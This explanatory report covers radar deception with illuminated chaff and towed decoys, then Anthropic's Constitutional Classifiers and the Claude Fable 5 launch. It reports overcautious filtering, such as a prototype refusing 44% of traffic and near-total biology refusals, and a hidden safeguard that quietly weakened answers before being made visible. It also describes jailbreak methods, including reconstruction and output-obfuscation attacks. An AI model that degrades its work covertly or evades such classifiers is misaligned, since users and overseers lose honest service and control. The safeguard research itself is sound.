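reflected jamming / aircraft's echo = (*J* / *P*) × (σ of cloud / σ of aircraft) × (*R* / *d*)²

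*J* and *P* are the effective radiated powers of the jammer and the radar, which are transmitter power multiplied by antenna gain. When the radar is 20 km from the cloud and the jammer is 100 m from it, the last factor is 40,000. A weak transmitter close to the cloud can therefore illuminate it more strongly than a powerful radar far away.

The same transmitter also leaks some signal straight to the radar. If it sends *a* times as much power toward the cloud as toward the radar, then

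reflected signal / direct signal = *a* × σ of cloud / (4π*d*²)

The cloud catches only a small part of the beam, so *a* has to be large. In this invented example, the aircraft has a radar cross-section of 6 m². The cloud has a cross-section of 50 m², which takes about 370,000 strips at this wavelength. The radar is 20 km away and has an effective radiated power of 10 megawatts. The third column gives the jammer power needed to make the cloud's echo ten times as strong as the aircraft's.

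| Time since release | Distance to cloud | Effective power toward the cloud | Value of *a* at which reflected and direct signals are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 50 m | 75 W | 630 |
| 0.4 s | 100 m | 300 W | 2,500 |
| 1 s | 250 m | 1.9 kW | 16,000 |
| 2 s | 500 m | 7.5 kW | 63,000 |

The aircraft has very little time. Chaff takes up to about half a second to open, and by then the aircraft is 125 m away. Two seconds after release, the jamming antenna would have to suppress its signal toward the radar by 48 dB. If the antenna points backward, the aircraft's body could block the signal toward a radar in front, but 48 dB is still a lot of suppression.

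The jammer needs more power as the missile approaches. At constant power, its signal loses 6 dB relative to the aircraft's echo each time the range halves, according to Geise's US Air Force briefing *ECM Techniques Generation* (1997). At 5 km, the powers in the table would have to be 16 times as high.

Leaks do less harm when the aircraft approaches head-on. The signal that leaks directly to the radar gains 8.3 kHz on the way, instead of losing 8.3 kHz on the way to the cloud. It arrives 33.3 kHz above the original frequency, like the echo of an object closing at 500 m/s. A velocity gate set at 16.7 kHz excludes it, but a radar that checks other speeds will find a strong signal coming from the aircraft's position. Some missiles can also home on a jammer's transmission.

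The tail chase needs no frequency correction but has the worst leak. The radar is behind the cloud, so the beam that lights the cloud also points at the radar. If the radar is directly in line, *a* is about 1, and at 100 m the direct signal is 2,500 times as strong as the reflected one. Both have the same Doppler shift, so a velocity gate can't separate them. The pilot or the dispenser has to put the cloud well to one side.

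Depending on the aircraft's course, illuminated chaff can also fail to give the radar a false direction. When an aircraft flies straight at a radar, a cloud released behind it lies on almost the same line, so a missile aimed at the cloud passes close to the aircraft. On a course 45 degrees off that line, the aircraft moves about 350 m sideways in two seconds, which separates it from the cloud by two degrees at a range of 10 km.

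### Bouncing signals off the ground and towing decoys

The ground catches far more of a jammer's beam than a chaff cloud does. *Radar jamming method and apparatus* (Starkey, 2011), a Canadian patent, describes a bomber that points a narrow beam at the ground so that an attacking fighter or missile homes on the lit patch. Starkey sets the same condition on leaks, that the signal scattered from the ground must be stronger than the signal received directly. In one example, with the bomber at 10,000 feet and the fighter at 40,000 feet, the jammer needs at most 3.5% of the fighter's radar power. With both at 10,000 feet, it needs 5% at five miles, and the requirement rises rapidly at closer range. The method works best when the bomber is below the fighter. Geise adds that the terrain spreads the signal's Doppler shift and that the signal weakens with altitude.

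A towed decoy, a small transmitter on a cable behind the aircraft, avoids the Doppler problem because it moves at the aircraft's speed and doesn't drift away within two seconds. Geise describes two designs. A repeater decoy receives, amplifies and transmits the radar's signal by itself, but its antennas are so close together that too much amplification would cause feedback. In the other design, the aircraft receives the signal, works out the deception and sends it to the decoy through an optical fibre. The antennas are then far enough apart to allow more amplification, and the aircraft can add false ranges and speeds.

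The cable has to be long enough to keep the aircraft outside the missile's lethal radius, but if a simple repeater trails too far behind, a radar with good range resolution can distinguish it from the aircraft. Geise also lists directions from which the decoy gives no protection, the risk from several missiles fired together, and the small number of decoys an aircraft can carry. Chaff cartridges are cheaper and more plentiful, which may be illuminated chaff's main advantage over a towed decoy.

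The evading side can also make the real target look like the decoy. *Defeating Theater Missile Defense Radars with Active Decoys* (Frankel, 1997) studied transponders that override the natural echoes of a warhead and its decoys and send the radar identical signals from each. *Broadband radar invisibility with time-dependent metasurfaces* (2021) describes a surface that varies the phase of each reflection. The surface can make a stationary object appear to move, or cancel a moving object's Doppler shift so that the radar's clutter filter removes the echo.

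### What a radar can measure besides Doppler

In the head-on case, the false Doppler shift makes the radar measure a closing speed of 250 m/s, but after a second the cloud is no closer. Masters lists comparing Doppler speed with the rate of change of range as a counter-countermeasure. A jammer can evade this check by delaying each pulse by 5 microseconds at first and then shortening the delay by 1.67 microseconds every second, which makes the cloud appear to approach at 250 m/s. This works for three seconds, until there is no delay left to remove.

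To continue, the jammer would have to replay a stored copy before the next pulse arrived. A radar can prevent this by starting each pulse at a random phase that the jammer can't predict. *A Sparse-Driven Anti-Velocity Deception Jamming Strategy Based on Pulse-Doppler Radar*, from 2018, uses random starting phases against jammers that store and modify the radar's signal. Random phases offer much less protection against a jammer that repeats each pulse as it arrives, because the copy then carries the correct phase. The range check also fails in a tail chase, since the delay grows naturally as the aircraft flies away from both the radar and the cloud.

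The radar can distinguish the cloud from an aircraft by how fast its bearing changes, if the aircraft is flying partly across the radar's view. At 10 km, the bearing of an aircraft flying 45 degrees off the line to the radar changes by about one degree per second, while that of a cloud in a 10 m/s crosswind changes by less than 0.06 degrees per second. The test does not work when the aircraft is flying straight at the radar, because its bearing then hardly changes either.

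Raising the frequency of the jammer's signal raises the frequency of every strip's echo by the same amount, so the echoes still differ according to the strips' speeds. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a difference of 1 m/s between strips changes the Doppler shift by 67 Hz. A radar that observes for a twentieth of a second can separate frequencies about 20 Hz apart, so the cloud's echo appears as a broad band where an aircraft's body would give a narrow line. Jet engines add weaker lines because their rotating blades modulate the echo. Geise lists these lines among the things a designer of a velocity jammer has to consider.

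The polarisation of the echo depends on how the strips are oriented, which the jammer cannot control. Radar engineers can compare the echo in the transmitted polarisation with the echo in the perpendicular one. For randomly oriented strips, these average one-fifth and one-fifteenth of a strip's peak echo, so the perpendicular echo is a third as strong. Smooth metal surfaces seen face-on return almost nothing in the perpendicular polarisation, although a whole aircraft or ship returns some.

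The best real-world evidence that polarisation can distinguish chaff comes from weather radar. American military aircraft often release chaff in training, and Kurdzo, Bennett and colleagues at MIT Lincoln Laboratory write that it resembles weather in strength and velocity. *Extended Polarimetric Observations of Chaff using the WSR-88D Weather Radar Network* (2022) examined hundreds of cases and found chaff nearly impossible to identify by echo strength alone but discernible in the polarisation data. However, a missile has to tell chaff from an aircraft rather than from rain, and it has only a few seconds to do so. *Discriminating Polarimetric Backscattering Characteristics between Chaff Jamming and Ships* (Wang and Xu, 2024) reported more than 90% accuracy in telling chaff from ships, but only in simulation.

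A radar with a wide bandwidth can also measure the target's length. A bandwidth of 1.5 GHz gives range cells 10 cm deep, so a 15 m fighter covers about 150 of them. Parts such as the engine intakes and tail produce a few strong peaks in the fighter's profile, and these peaks keep their relative positions. A chaff cloud's profile is more diffuse and changes as the strips move.

Imaging adds detail across the line of sight but takes longer. As an aircraft turns relative to the radar, its parts move toward or away from the radar at slightly different speeds, and the radar can sort them by Doppler shift. At a wavelength of 3 cm, a turn of three degrees gives a resolution of about 30 cm. An aircraft flying straight across the beam at 10 km takes about two seconds to turn that far relative to the radar. An aircraft flying straight at the radar hardly turns, so the radar can't form an image until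 it manoeuvres.

### Recognition by machine learning in 2025 and 2026

Recent research combines many of these clues with trained classifiers. *Anti-Chaff Jamming Method of Radar Based on Real Dataset and Residual Attention* (2025), from Nanjing University of Science and Technology, used real echoes, which are rare in this field. The researchers released chaff in front of a radar working at 34 to 35.5 GHz and collected 12,000 range profiles. They trained a neural network on 70% of these and an equal number of target profiles. It classified the remaining 30% with 97.10% accuracy, compared with 94.35% for a simpler network.

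The team then collected 2,000 more profiles at different heights and distances and, for the chaff, different wind speeds. Accuracy fell to 94.85%, so the error rate nearly doubled even though the same team used similar equipment. The targets were also corner reflectors, metal shapes that return a strong, simple echo, rather than aircraft. A corner reflector is probably easier to distinguish from a diffuse cloud than a manoeuvring fighter is.

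Do‘smatov, Juraev and Li (2026), in *Feature Based on Detection of Aviation Decoy Targets*, studied aircraft but used only simulated echoes. Their classifier looks at how an echo's strength varies over time, how random it is and which frequencies it contains. In 10,000 simulated cases it was right 94.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a threshold on echo strength. The 94.7% figure doesn't quite fit the paper's other reported results, in which the system recognised more than 96% of real aircraft and misclassified fewer than 3.5% of decoys. Those rates would put overall accuracy above 96% whatever the mix of cases.

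The simulation included plain chaff, towed decoys and repeaters, each in a separate scenario. Illuminated chaff combines a repeater with chaff, so neither this result nor the Nanjing one measures how well a classifier would recognise it. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes mixed jamming as a general weakness of recognition from range profiles, because most existing methods assume that the target's echo arrives alone or only mildly corrupted.

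Noise also matters, because a distant missile would often receive weak signals. A 2026 Chinese paper on telling ships apart, *基于ARDS-Net双路径融合的实测双极化HRRP非均匀样本舰船识别方法*, used measured echoes in two polarisations. Its network was right 91.11% of the time when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, and 52.94% of the time when the two were equally strong.

Decoy designers are also adapting to the new tests. Wu, Pang and colleagues write in *Identification Method for Icosahedron Triangular Trihedral Corner Reflector and Vessels* that a many-sided corner reflector has made ships harder to identify. In response, they propose combining polarisation with range.

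### When illuminated chaff first appeared

Both ideas behind illuminated chaff were public by 1981. Masters describes how a Doppler radar can tell chaff from an aircraft and, separately, how to fake a Doppler shift. The textbook says that jamming techniques often work better in combination, but its table of contents doesn't list illuminated chaff.

The earliest dated public description found so far is Inknowvation (1985), a listing of a US Army research award. It proposes restoring high Doppler frequencies to chaff by lighting special strips with a modulated microwave source. The strips are nonlinear, so they can mix two signals. Each would combine the radar's signal with the aircraft's modulation and send back a shifted echo. In principle, the aircraft could transmit on a frequency that the radar does not receive, which would solve the problem of leaks. The listing describes plans to make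 and test samples but gives no results.

A US patent, *Microarc chaff*, addresses the same weakness differently. Its strips widen the range of frequencies in their echo, so that some of the echo falls at the frequencies a fast target would produce.

Engineers may have had illuminated chaff long before 1985. Starkey applied for the patent on bouncing signals off the ground in May 1966, and in it he already recommended using a repeater against pulse-Doppler radars. The US patent office didn't grant it until March 2011, probably because the governments involved kept it secret. An inventor who could illuminate the ground with a repeater in 1966 could also have thought of illuminating chaff.

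There is almost no public record of illuminated chaff being used in combat. EMSOPEDIA explains the technique with a generic example and names no aircraft, missile or battle. Masters left out most information on equipment then in service because it was classified, and referred readers to a separate secret volume. The calculations show that illuminated chaff can work for a second or two if the aircraft, cloud and radar are well placed, but there are no public figures for how often it has saved an aircraft. The lack of figures is little evidence either way, since an air force has reason to keep quiet about a technique whether it succeeds or fails.

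## Constitutional Classifiers, 2025–26: one AI filter and its successors

The record of AI safety filters covers only a few years, but it is more open than the record of illuminated chaff. Anthropic has published test results for several versions of one filter, Constitutional Classifiers, including some of the attacks that got through.

The earliest filters for online text were lists of forbidden words. A word list blocks a nurse who asks about poisoning and misses a harmful request that avoids the listed words. Companies therefore turned to moderation models, which are classifiers trained on examples labelled by people. These handle context better but need new labelled examples for every new kind of harm. Chatbot makers relied mainly on training the model itself to refuse. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), almost anyone could once easily use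 universal jailbreaks that defeated this training. Companies kept refusal training and added classifiers that judge what an exchange is about. The title of United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent* sums up this change.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version, which starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary English that name permitted and forbidden kinds of content. The rules on chemical weapons permit explaining high-school chemistry but forbid purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is needed because a classifier that learned only from forbidden examples would tend to block anything about chemistry.

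Language models then turn the rules into training data. A model without refusal training writes requests for every category on both lists, and then answers them. Another model removes any refusals from the answers. The researchers create more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also give a model descriptions of known techniques and have it generate new attacks. Finally, they add harmless requests from contractors. To cover a new danger, the company can edit the rules and generate a new training set without waiting for people to label examples.

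The first version used two separate classifiers: an input classifier that checked the request and an output classifier that checked the answer as the model wrote it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier used the text so far to estimate whether the complete answer would be harmful. If its score crossed a threshold, the system stopped the answer at that point.

Once the system has stopped an answer it can't resume it, so the highest score so far decides the outcome. Training on the highest score alone is unstable, because only one token in each answer then provides a correction. The researchers therefore blended two scores:

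training score = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by the time training is three-quarters complete.

The output classifier checked each answer without the request that prompted it, so a user could try to get an answer that looked harmless on its own. Sharma and colleagues anticipated this and trained the input classifier to block requests for coded answers.

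### A prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active over two months. They tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the report answered, and paid out $95,000 in total. The testers knew how the system worked, and for most of the programme they could revise a report once after learning which answers had passed.

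The paper's title refers to thousands of hours of testing, for which the central estimate is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Sharma and colleagues calculated this from usage logs and adjusted it using the hours testers reported, which may have been too high.

A language model compiled a grading checklist for each question from the answers of a model without safeguards. Another model counted how many points on the checklist a tester's answer contained. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average. A jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced passing answers to all ten questions.

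None of the 113 reports passed on all ten questions. Nine passed on more than six, but when the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report passed on more than five. One report at first seemed to pass on all ten, but it had benefited from a software fault that let the system send up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged an answer.

The grading made some attacks look more successful than they were. According to Sharma and colleagues, the best reports mostly exploited the checklist by collecting points for general technical detail that would not have helped much with a weapon. The payment rules may have had the opposite effect, because testers had no reason to improve an answer once it reached half the detail.

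A bigger limitation is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Few people would use such a filter, so the test showed that strong protection was possible but not that it was practical.

Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, criticised the focus on universal jailbreaks. In Willison's view, an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues' reason for the focus is that a novice would need reliable help with many steps and couldn't tell which answers were wrong. They illustrate this with a simple model based on their most successful tester, who got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions by combining reports. If each step has a 60% chance of a detailed answer, the chance of getting one at all of ten steps is

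0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

The calculation assumes a novice attacker and steps that are independent and equally hard. In the same model, an expert who is stuck on a single step has a 60% chance, so Willison's criticism is strongest for skilled attackers. Anthropic partly accepts this in its safeguards report, acknowledging that protection is weaker where a small amount of guidance would be enough.

### Cutting the refusals

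The first major revision therefore dealt with false positives. Sharma and colleagues greatly expanded the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The new method refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic when it used the prototype's rules.

The figures Anthropic publicised come from a narrower version that covered only chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, this version raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was not statistically significant. It increased the computation needed to produce an answer by 23.7%. The effect on chemistry questions was more noticeable.

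Anthropic tested this version with automated attacks instead of human attackers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, reports that 86% of generated jailbreak prompts worked on Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% worked with the classifiers added. The test set included techniques the researchers had kept out of the training data, but it was fixed in advance, so no attacker could adapt after a failure.

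The researchers also replayed a tenth of the testers' earlier prompts to compare the layers of defence. The model with no safeguards gave a passing answer to about 16% of them. The rate was low because testers had altered the questions so much to avoid the filter. Refusal training lowered it only to 14%, while the input classifier lowered it to 2% and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

### The public challenge of February 2025

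From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a demonstration version. Participants had to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and could see whether an automated grader had passed each answer. Two days in, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of effort. More than 339 people must have tried, because that is also the number who passed the first question.

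Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged one participant's method universal and another's borderline, because the second method needed parts of the answer and had to be changed from question to question. The other two participants needed more than one method to get detailed answers to all eight questions. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

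The winners each needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate, and 50 on average. Even after passing seven levels, participants needed at least three more hours for the eighth. Their passing answers were also less complete than an unguarded model's, earning about 69% as many points on average across the eight questions. Anthropic thinks this is largely because participants moved to the next question as soon as they passed.

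The challenge was easier than a real attack, partly because participants had a grader to confirm that an answer was correct, and someone trying to make a weapon does not. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that participants could study a fixed target. In normal operation, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the filter and retrained the classifiers. The result measures how long one unpatched version lasted against motivated people.

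Several of the successful methods disguised the text so that the output classifier did not recognise it. Sharma and colleagues had trained the input classifier to block such attempts, but some got past it.

### The first release and a test of patching

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers of this kind, mainly to block help with biological weapons. Anthropic warned that these classifiers might be less robust than the ones in the challenge, because they were smaller and had a lower target for false positives.

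The tests before release were mostly encouraging. The new classifiers blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts made by applying known disguises to 25 biology questions. They also blocked 98.3% of successful attacks from the earlier bounty programme, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood that programme, so the share that got through fell by three-quarters. Both tests used attacks that Anthropic already had, so they are weak evidence of how well the classifiers would block new ones.

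Anthropic also measured how well it could patch the filter. Its researchers split about 16,000 prompts from the earlier testing into two halves by date. A language model wrote variations on the attacks in the first half, and the researchers retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of attacks in the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, although deploying a new classifier could take days.

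The patch raised false positives on a set of difficult biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected more examples of harmless advanced biology to reverse most of the increase.

This experiment probably overstates how long a patch would last. The people who wrote the second half of the prompts were attacking the old classifier without knowing about the patch. Their attacks resembled the earlier ones partly because nothing had forced them to change. An adaptive attacker would notice that a method had stopped working and look for another. The experiment does show that a patch can block both a known attack and others similar to it.

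Anthropic forecast that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It based this on how hard jailbreaks were to find and how quickly they could be patched. It also noted that few attackers had yet practised against classifiers, since most AI models did not have them.

### Two attacks on separate checks

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing revealed in the design. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters a harmful request through harmless-looking material and has the model put it together, so the input classifier finds nothing to block. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer, sometimes so well that nobody could understand it without the request, which the output classifier did not have.

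More training examples could have covered particular disguises, but no change of threshold could supply the missing request.

The disguises also made the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 difficult science questions with four options each. It normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% with one attack's disguise and 32.3% with another's, not far above the 25% it would get by guessing. The gap between the two attacks concerned the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find a disguise that reduced accuracy less.

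### Checking the request and answer together

The solution was an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the request. It first scores the request alone, then scores the growing answer in batches of tokens. Anthropic found that its existing input classifier could do this without special training.

The researchers compared the designs by running bounty programmes on both. They counted a bypass as high-risk if it worked on at least six of eight questions, again with half the detail of an unguarded model. The separate classifiers had 13 high-risk bypasses in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the testers' own account. One of the 2 bypasses of the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, and took 100 hours.

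These numbers are small. If the two designs had been equally robust, the exchange classifier would still have had two or fewer of the 15 bypasses about a quarter of the time by chance. The explanation for the improvement is convincing, but this comparison alone does not prove it.

The exchange classifier also used 50% more compute than the separate pair, because a larger model now had to check every answer. The next two changes were mainly meant to reduce the compute needed.

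### A cheap check before an expensive one

In the two-stage version, a small classifier checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. A false alarm in the first stage only triggers a second check, so Anthropic could set the first stage's threshold low enough to catch nearly all the attacks in its test data. About 10% of traffic went to the second stage.

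The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the larger second-stage one. For every 100 exchanges, the first stage therefore used as much compute as about 33 checks by the larger classifier, and the second stage added 10 checks, for a total of about 43 instead of 100. Newer models and more efficient software reduced the total to less than a fifth of the compute used by the single exchange classifier.

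Testers found five high-risk bypasses in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the exchange classifier's rate. None answered all eight questions in detail comparable to an unguarded model's. But according to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for this version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

That footnote shows the limits of a bounty programme as a measure of security. Bounty hunters stop when the expected prize no longer justifies the work, while a government laboratory or a determined criminal may continue. Testers with more information can also attack more efficiently. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving American and British government testers direct access to classifier scores so that they could refine their attacks. It says that sustained work of this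 kind uncovers more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation.

### Using the model's internal activity

The version that Cunningham and colleagues call production-grade replaces the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe. As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. The probe multiplies each activation *a* by a learned weight *w* and adds the results to a constant *b*:

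score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

A high score means the pattern of activity resembles the patterns from harmful exchanges in the training data. The probe adds very little computation because it reuses work the main model has already done. For an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, some 20,000 times as many.

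A single odd token can produce a high score by accident, so the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training. In use, the system keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

The labels caused a harder problem. Suppose that two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one of them later turns to weapons. Each training label covers a whole conversation, so the identical openings have opposite labels, and ordinary training would push the probe toward a score of 50% for both. The researchers instead gave each token a weight in training that grows exponentially with its averaged score:

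weight ∝ e^score

A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe can score the opening of a harmful conversation as harmless with almost no penalty, and training concentrates on the part where the harm appears. The same rule heavily penalises a confident "harmful" score in a harmless conversation.

The probe let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded attacks, nearly as few as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifier did. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. The researchers chose the best mix using the same attacks they measured it on, which slightly inflates the result, but an equal mix did almost as well.

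In the production system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. Anthropic's plain-language account of the work, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, argues that a probe is also harder to fool, because an attacker can shape what a model writes more easily than its internal activity. This is plausible, but the published tests did not examine it separately. The recorded attacks came from people trying to get past other filters, so none was designed to mislead a probe.

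Human testers then attacked the whole system for an estimated 1,736 hours. They made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk bypass, after 30 hours of work, but no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues do not say whether the experts who had beaten the two-stage version also attacked this one.

### How much the later versions improved

Cunningham and colleagues compared all four designs. In the table, compute use is relative to the separate classifiers, and the universal jailbreaks are those from the bounty programmes.

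| System | High-risk bypasses | Attempts | Bypasses per million attempts | Universal jailbreaks | Computing cost | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (production) | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

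Anthropic reports that the production system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The improvement in robustness is less certain. Together the three newer systems had 8 high-risk bypasses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. If all four designs were equally robust, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 20. The last decrease, from 8.8 to 5.1 per million, depends on a single bypass and could easily be luck.

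The tests also changed. For the two-stage and production systems, Anthropic raised the top prize to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave testers sample questions with their checklists. These changes should have made bypasses easier to find, so the rates may understate how good the newer systems are. But Anthropic also cut the rewards for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Testers therefore had less reason to report a method that worked on six or seven questions, even though it would still have counted as high-risk.

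Anthropic also says that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but these figures come from different measurements. The 0.38% was a statistically insignificant increase in refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, for a filter on chemical weapons. The 0.05% is the share of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic that the production system flagged in a December 2025 trial. In Anthropic's own comparison, the old design refused 0.073% of real traffic, so the fall was closer to a third. In the same comparison, the production system refused slightly more than the two versions before it.

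### Continuous revision, and a filter switched off

By early 2026 the classifiers no longer came in clear generations. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had changed them repeatedly to make them more robust and to cut costs. It generally ran a dedicated bounty programme on the new system before a significant change. The top reward for a new universal jailbreak had risen to $45,000, and an average of more than 100 people a month had taken part since May 2025. Anthropic could train on all their attempts, including the failed ones.

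Some customers used the models without the classifiers. One large life-sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users also had them. American officials with security clearances could use a separate version on isolated government networks. Exemptions let an AI company keep a strict filter for the public without stopping legitimate research, but someone could get past the filter by stealing an exempt user's account.

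In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed the largest known failure, which did not involve a jailbreak. Contractors had held about 133 million exchanges with its models while the biology classifiers blocked nothing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with this access, many without checks that could have stopped a dangerous applicant. The gap lasted eleven months, according to a security blog's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

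Most contractors were presumably doing ordinary work, so the number of exchanges is not a measure of the harm that resulted. Bounty programmes could not have found the fault, because their participants attacked a system with the classifiers on. The prototype's 128-token leak was a smaller problem of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues had already concluded from their own testing that software faults can work as jailbreaks, and had recommended testing the complete system as well as the classifier.

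Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that extended this work to more subjects, including cybersecurity. It set them to block more borderline requests than in any earlier launch. After a bypass and a temporary withdrawal, Anthropic adjusted the biology classifier in August to block far fewer harmless requests, as its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes.

Its successor, Claude Fable 5.1, kept those biology safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, the company chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity because the new model was better at it. The classifiers still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, though they were more likely to trigger than Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which does not rule out less serious ones.

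## Claude Fable 5, June to August 2026: a bypass, a withdrawal and a new classifier

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday, 9 June 2026. That Friday, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a reported bypass of its filters, and Anthropic switched it off for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Few other cases show a single bypass, its patch and the patch's side effects so clearly, although most of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

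Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations working on defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. It would offer the model to the public only with strong safeguards, above all classifiers. When a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, the system sent it to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, and told the user. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

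### The safety margin

Cybersecurity requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders do much of the same work, such as searching software for flaws. Anthropic sorts these requests into four classes and calls two of them "dual use" because they can serve either side.

| Class | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
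| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models would miss | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, installing security updates | Allow |

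Anthropic's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Most of these requests belong to the low-risk class, and some are entirely benign. For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin so wide that a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

A margin also makes jailbreaks less useful. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and harmful ones normally score at least 80. If the threshold is 80, a disguise that lowers scores by 10 points gets a harmful request that would normally score 85 past the filter. If the threshold is 50, the same disguise only lets through requests that would have scored between 50 and 60, which are probably harmless. The harmful request would need a disguise that lowered its score by more than 35 points.

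Anthropic therefore has a third grade, the minor jailbreak, below the narrow and universal kinds. A minor jailbreak lets through only requests that fall inside the safety margin. On 30 June, Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor.

The margin affected some users far more than others. At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback. The testing firm Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly on science questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions, so a biologist could hardly use the model for work.

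### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard for requests for help developing frontier language models, the most advanced systems of the kind Anthropic builds. The model still answered these requests, but Anthropic deliberately made its answers less effective without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had disclosed this in the model's system card, a document on its capabilities and safety, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

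Critics felt that a tool should either do what a user asks or tell the user that it won't. Others objected to the restriction itself. Jeremy Howard, a cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, argued for the opposite rule (quoted in Fortune, 2026). To slow down AI that improves itself, he wrote, the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else should have access to it.

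On 10 June, one day after the release, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as they already did for cybersecurity and biology. In an explanation reproduced by Willison, the company wrote, "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust". It said that making them robust takes time, whereas it could aim a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives. It called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

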